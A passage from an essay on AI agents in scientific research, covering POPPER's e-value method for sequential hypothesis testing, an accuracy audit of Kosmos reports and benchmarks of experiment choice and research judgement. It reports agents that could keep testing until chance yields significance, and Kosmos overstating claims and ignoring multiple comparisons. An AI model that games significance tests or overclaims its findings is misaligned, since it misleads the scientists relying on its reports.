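An AI agent can propose tests that its designers never thought of, but this freedom also lets it keep testing until a result is significant, which will eventually happen by chance. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system that addresses this problem. The system tries to refute hypotheses, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued scientists should do with their theories.

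One agent takes a hypothesis and proposes a measurable consequence of it. Another agent carries out the test and obtains a P-value. POPPER then converts the P-value into an e-value, a number that would be at most 1 on average if the null hypothesis were true. One standard conversion is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{P}}$$

An e-value is like the payout from a fair bet of £1 against the null hypothesis. If someone starts with £1 and stakes all their money on each new bet, they end up with the product of the payouts. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that they ever reach £20 is at most one in 20, however they choose the next bet and whenever they decide to stop. An agent that waits for the product to reach 20 before rejecting the null hypothesis therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%.

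Suppose the mouse laboratory's agent runs three experiments:

| Experiment | P-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force with the compound | 0.002 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Repeat with a lower dose | 0.30 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| Repeat with new mice | 0.03 | 2.9 | 29.5 |

The agent can stop after the third experiment. It could not have stopped after the first, even though P was 0.002, because a single experiment needs a P of about 0.0006 to give an e-value of 20. The requirement is this strict because the agent is allowed to run as many experiments as it chooses.

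The guarantee holds only if each P-value is valid given everything the agent has already seen, and multiplying can't reveal whether it is. If the agent analyses the same data ten times in nearly the same way, it counts the same evidence repeatedly, and the product will reach 20 in about 14% of cases where there is no effect. A fault in the experiment also undermines the guarantee. If the technician always tests the compound in the afternoon, the time of day alone could produce P = 0.05 in four experiments, which is enough to take the product to 25.

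The tests also have to bear on the hypothesis, meaning that the effect the agent is testing for has to be absent if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that the compound lets more calcium into the muscle cells, but the compound actually works by making the muscle fibres more sensitive to calcium. The force will still rise in experiment after experiment, and the product could reach the thousands even though the proposed mechanism doesn't exist. The agent would have made no statistical mistake, because the difference in force is real.

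This is the gap between a statistical and a scientific hypothesis again, and to bridge it an agent has to know enough about muscle to choose a better test. According to its paper, POPPER can work in any setting that produces valid P-values, including a laboratory, although the demonstration used a fixed database. Like the other methods with guarantees, it depends on assumptions, but it does solve the problem of when to stop.

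### Good analysis and weaker interpretation

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, carries out much more of a study. A scientist gives it a data set and a broad objective. For up to 12 hours, its agents analyse the data, read papers and propose new hypotheses. It then writes reports that cite either a paper or the underlying code for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports.

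| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines results | 57.9% |

This pattern is what one would expect from Lew's argument, since the system did better at calculating than at interpreting the results. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, though. They correspond to 11 accurate interpretations out of 19, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 80%, and statements from the same report are no more independent than cells from the same mouse. Mitchener and colleagues think the weakness is probably due to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also noticed that it made overly strong claims.

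Two of its studies show how this can happen. In the first, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled to about 22°C, a state that protects the brain from injury. It found that the biggest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates closely matched the human team's estimates, which it had not seen. It then concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, which doesn't show how fast the cells were making it. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the conclusion about new nucleotides isn't definitive.

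The other study concerned a genetic variant linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Kosmos had predicted that the variant affects the binding of 12 proteins that switch genes on and off, and it looked for those proteins among the known regulators of five nearby genes. It found one significant match, the protein ATF3 (P = 0.042). If it had run one independent test per protein, chance alone would produce at least one P-value that small about 40% of the time. The report still included ATF3 in "a plausible protective pathway". Other data supported a role for one of the five genes, but that does not establish a role for ATF3.

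A statistician would recognise this as the green jelly bean problem, where running many tests makes a false positive likely. Any modern language model can explain multiple comparisons, but Kosmos failed to account for them when writing up its own result, as people often do.

### Choosing the next experiment

The Kosmos evaluation is a year old, and models have improved quickly since. It also didn't measure whether the system chose the most useful analyses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something close to this in AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model in a new way and testing how well it performs.

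To separate the choice of experiments from the programming, the researchers had the model under test describe each experiment and interpret the results, while another AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same programming agent and time limits, and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. If the experts' best attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model was twice as efficient.

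Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This result suggests that choosing experiments may not remain a human speciality.

The same study found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers began by running the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance. They then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

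A model can probably succeed on these tasks despite this habit because mistakes do little harm. If it wrongly counts a change as an improvement, it loses some computing time and soon gets another score. The mouse laboratory has no score that shows whether the compound works. To see how much the clear scores mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, but four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

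Success also did not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that was new to the literature, but the human experts had not invented one either.

Biology gives agents less feedback. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. An agent saw what the laboratory knew at the time and had to commit to the next step. The researchers graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best performers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

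According to Reilly and colleagues, the agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. This looks like the reverse of the pattern in AI research, where models chose experiments efficiently but judged results poorly, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. TasteVal rewarded a good final result, however the agent reached it. LabBench rewarded agreement with one laboratory, which may not have made the best choice, so an agent with a better idea than the biologists would have lost marks.

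Agents also have trouble judging which questions are worth asking. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs on AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Both evaluations depend on somebody's opinion of what is good, and experts may agree on an idea only because it is fashionable.

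Experimental medicine still has few reported examples of AI completing a whole study. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reports that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but that the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer cheaply and almost instantly. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, and their results usually answer the question only in part.

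### Does the judge have to be human?

Lew's claim that a calculation cannot draw scientific conclusions is about the statistical calculation, which has only the data and the model. The claim holds even if an AI agent, which is itself a computer program, can draw sound conclusions, because the agent also uses what it has learned elsewhere about muscle, temperature and the habits of technicians. Given only the twelve force readings, neither an agent nor a pharmacologist could discover that the afternoon was warm. Somebody or something has to supply the extra knowledge and reason well with it, but the argument doesn't require that to be a person.

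Whether a person is needed at present is a practical question that depends on the task. An agent that could read the room's thermometer and the technician's schedule might notice the problem before anyone else did. If nobody recorded the temperature, a person who felt the heat in the laboratory has the advantage. King believes that human scientists are still better at this unwritten experimental knowledge, and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. The second belief fits the evaluations above, but the first is harder to test because unwritten knowledge is difficult to put in a benchmark.

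People also still have to check the output. A typical Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so experts have to spend a lot of time checking. A second AI system could do some of this work, but AI reviewers have passed reports that reached opposite conclusions from the same data. A reviewer that learned from the same sources as the agent may also miss the same errors.

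Even if agents became better scientists than we are, there would be another reason to involve people. As Rudner argued, how much evidence to require depends on how bad a mistake would be. An agent could have estimated the benefit of aspirin in the pregnancy trial, calculated the risk of each kind of error, and explained both clearly. But the women in the trial, and those whose doctors would act on its results, would still have good reason to want a say in which error to risk.
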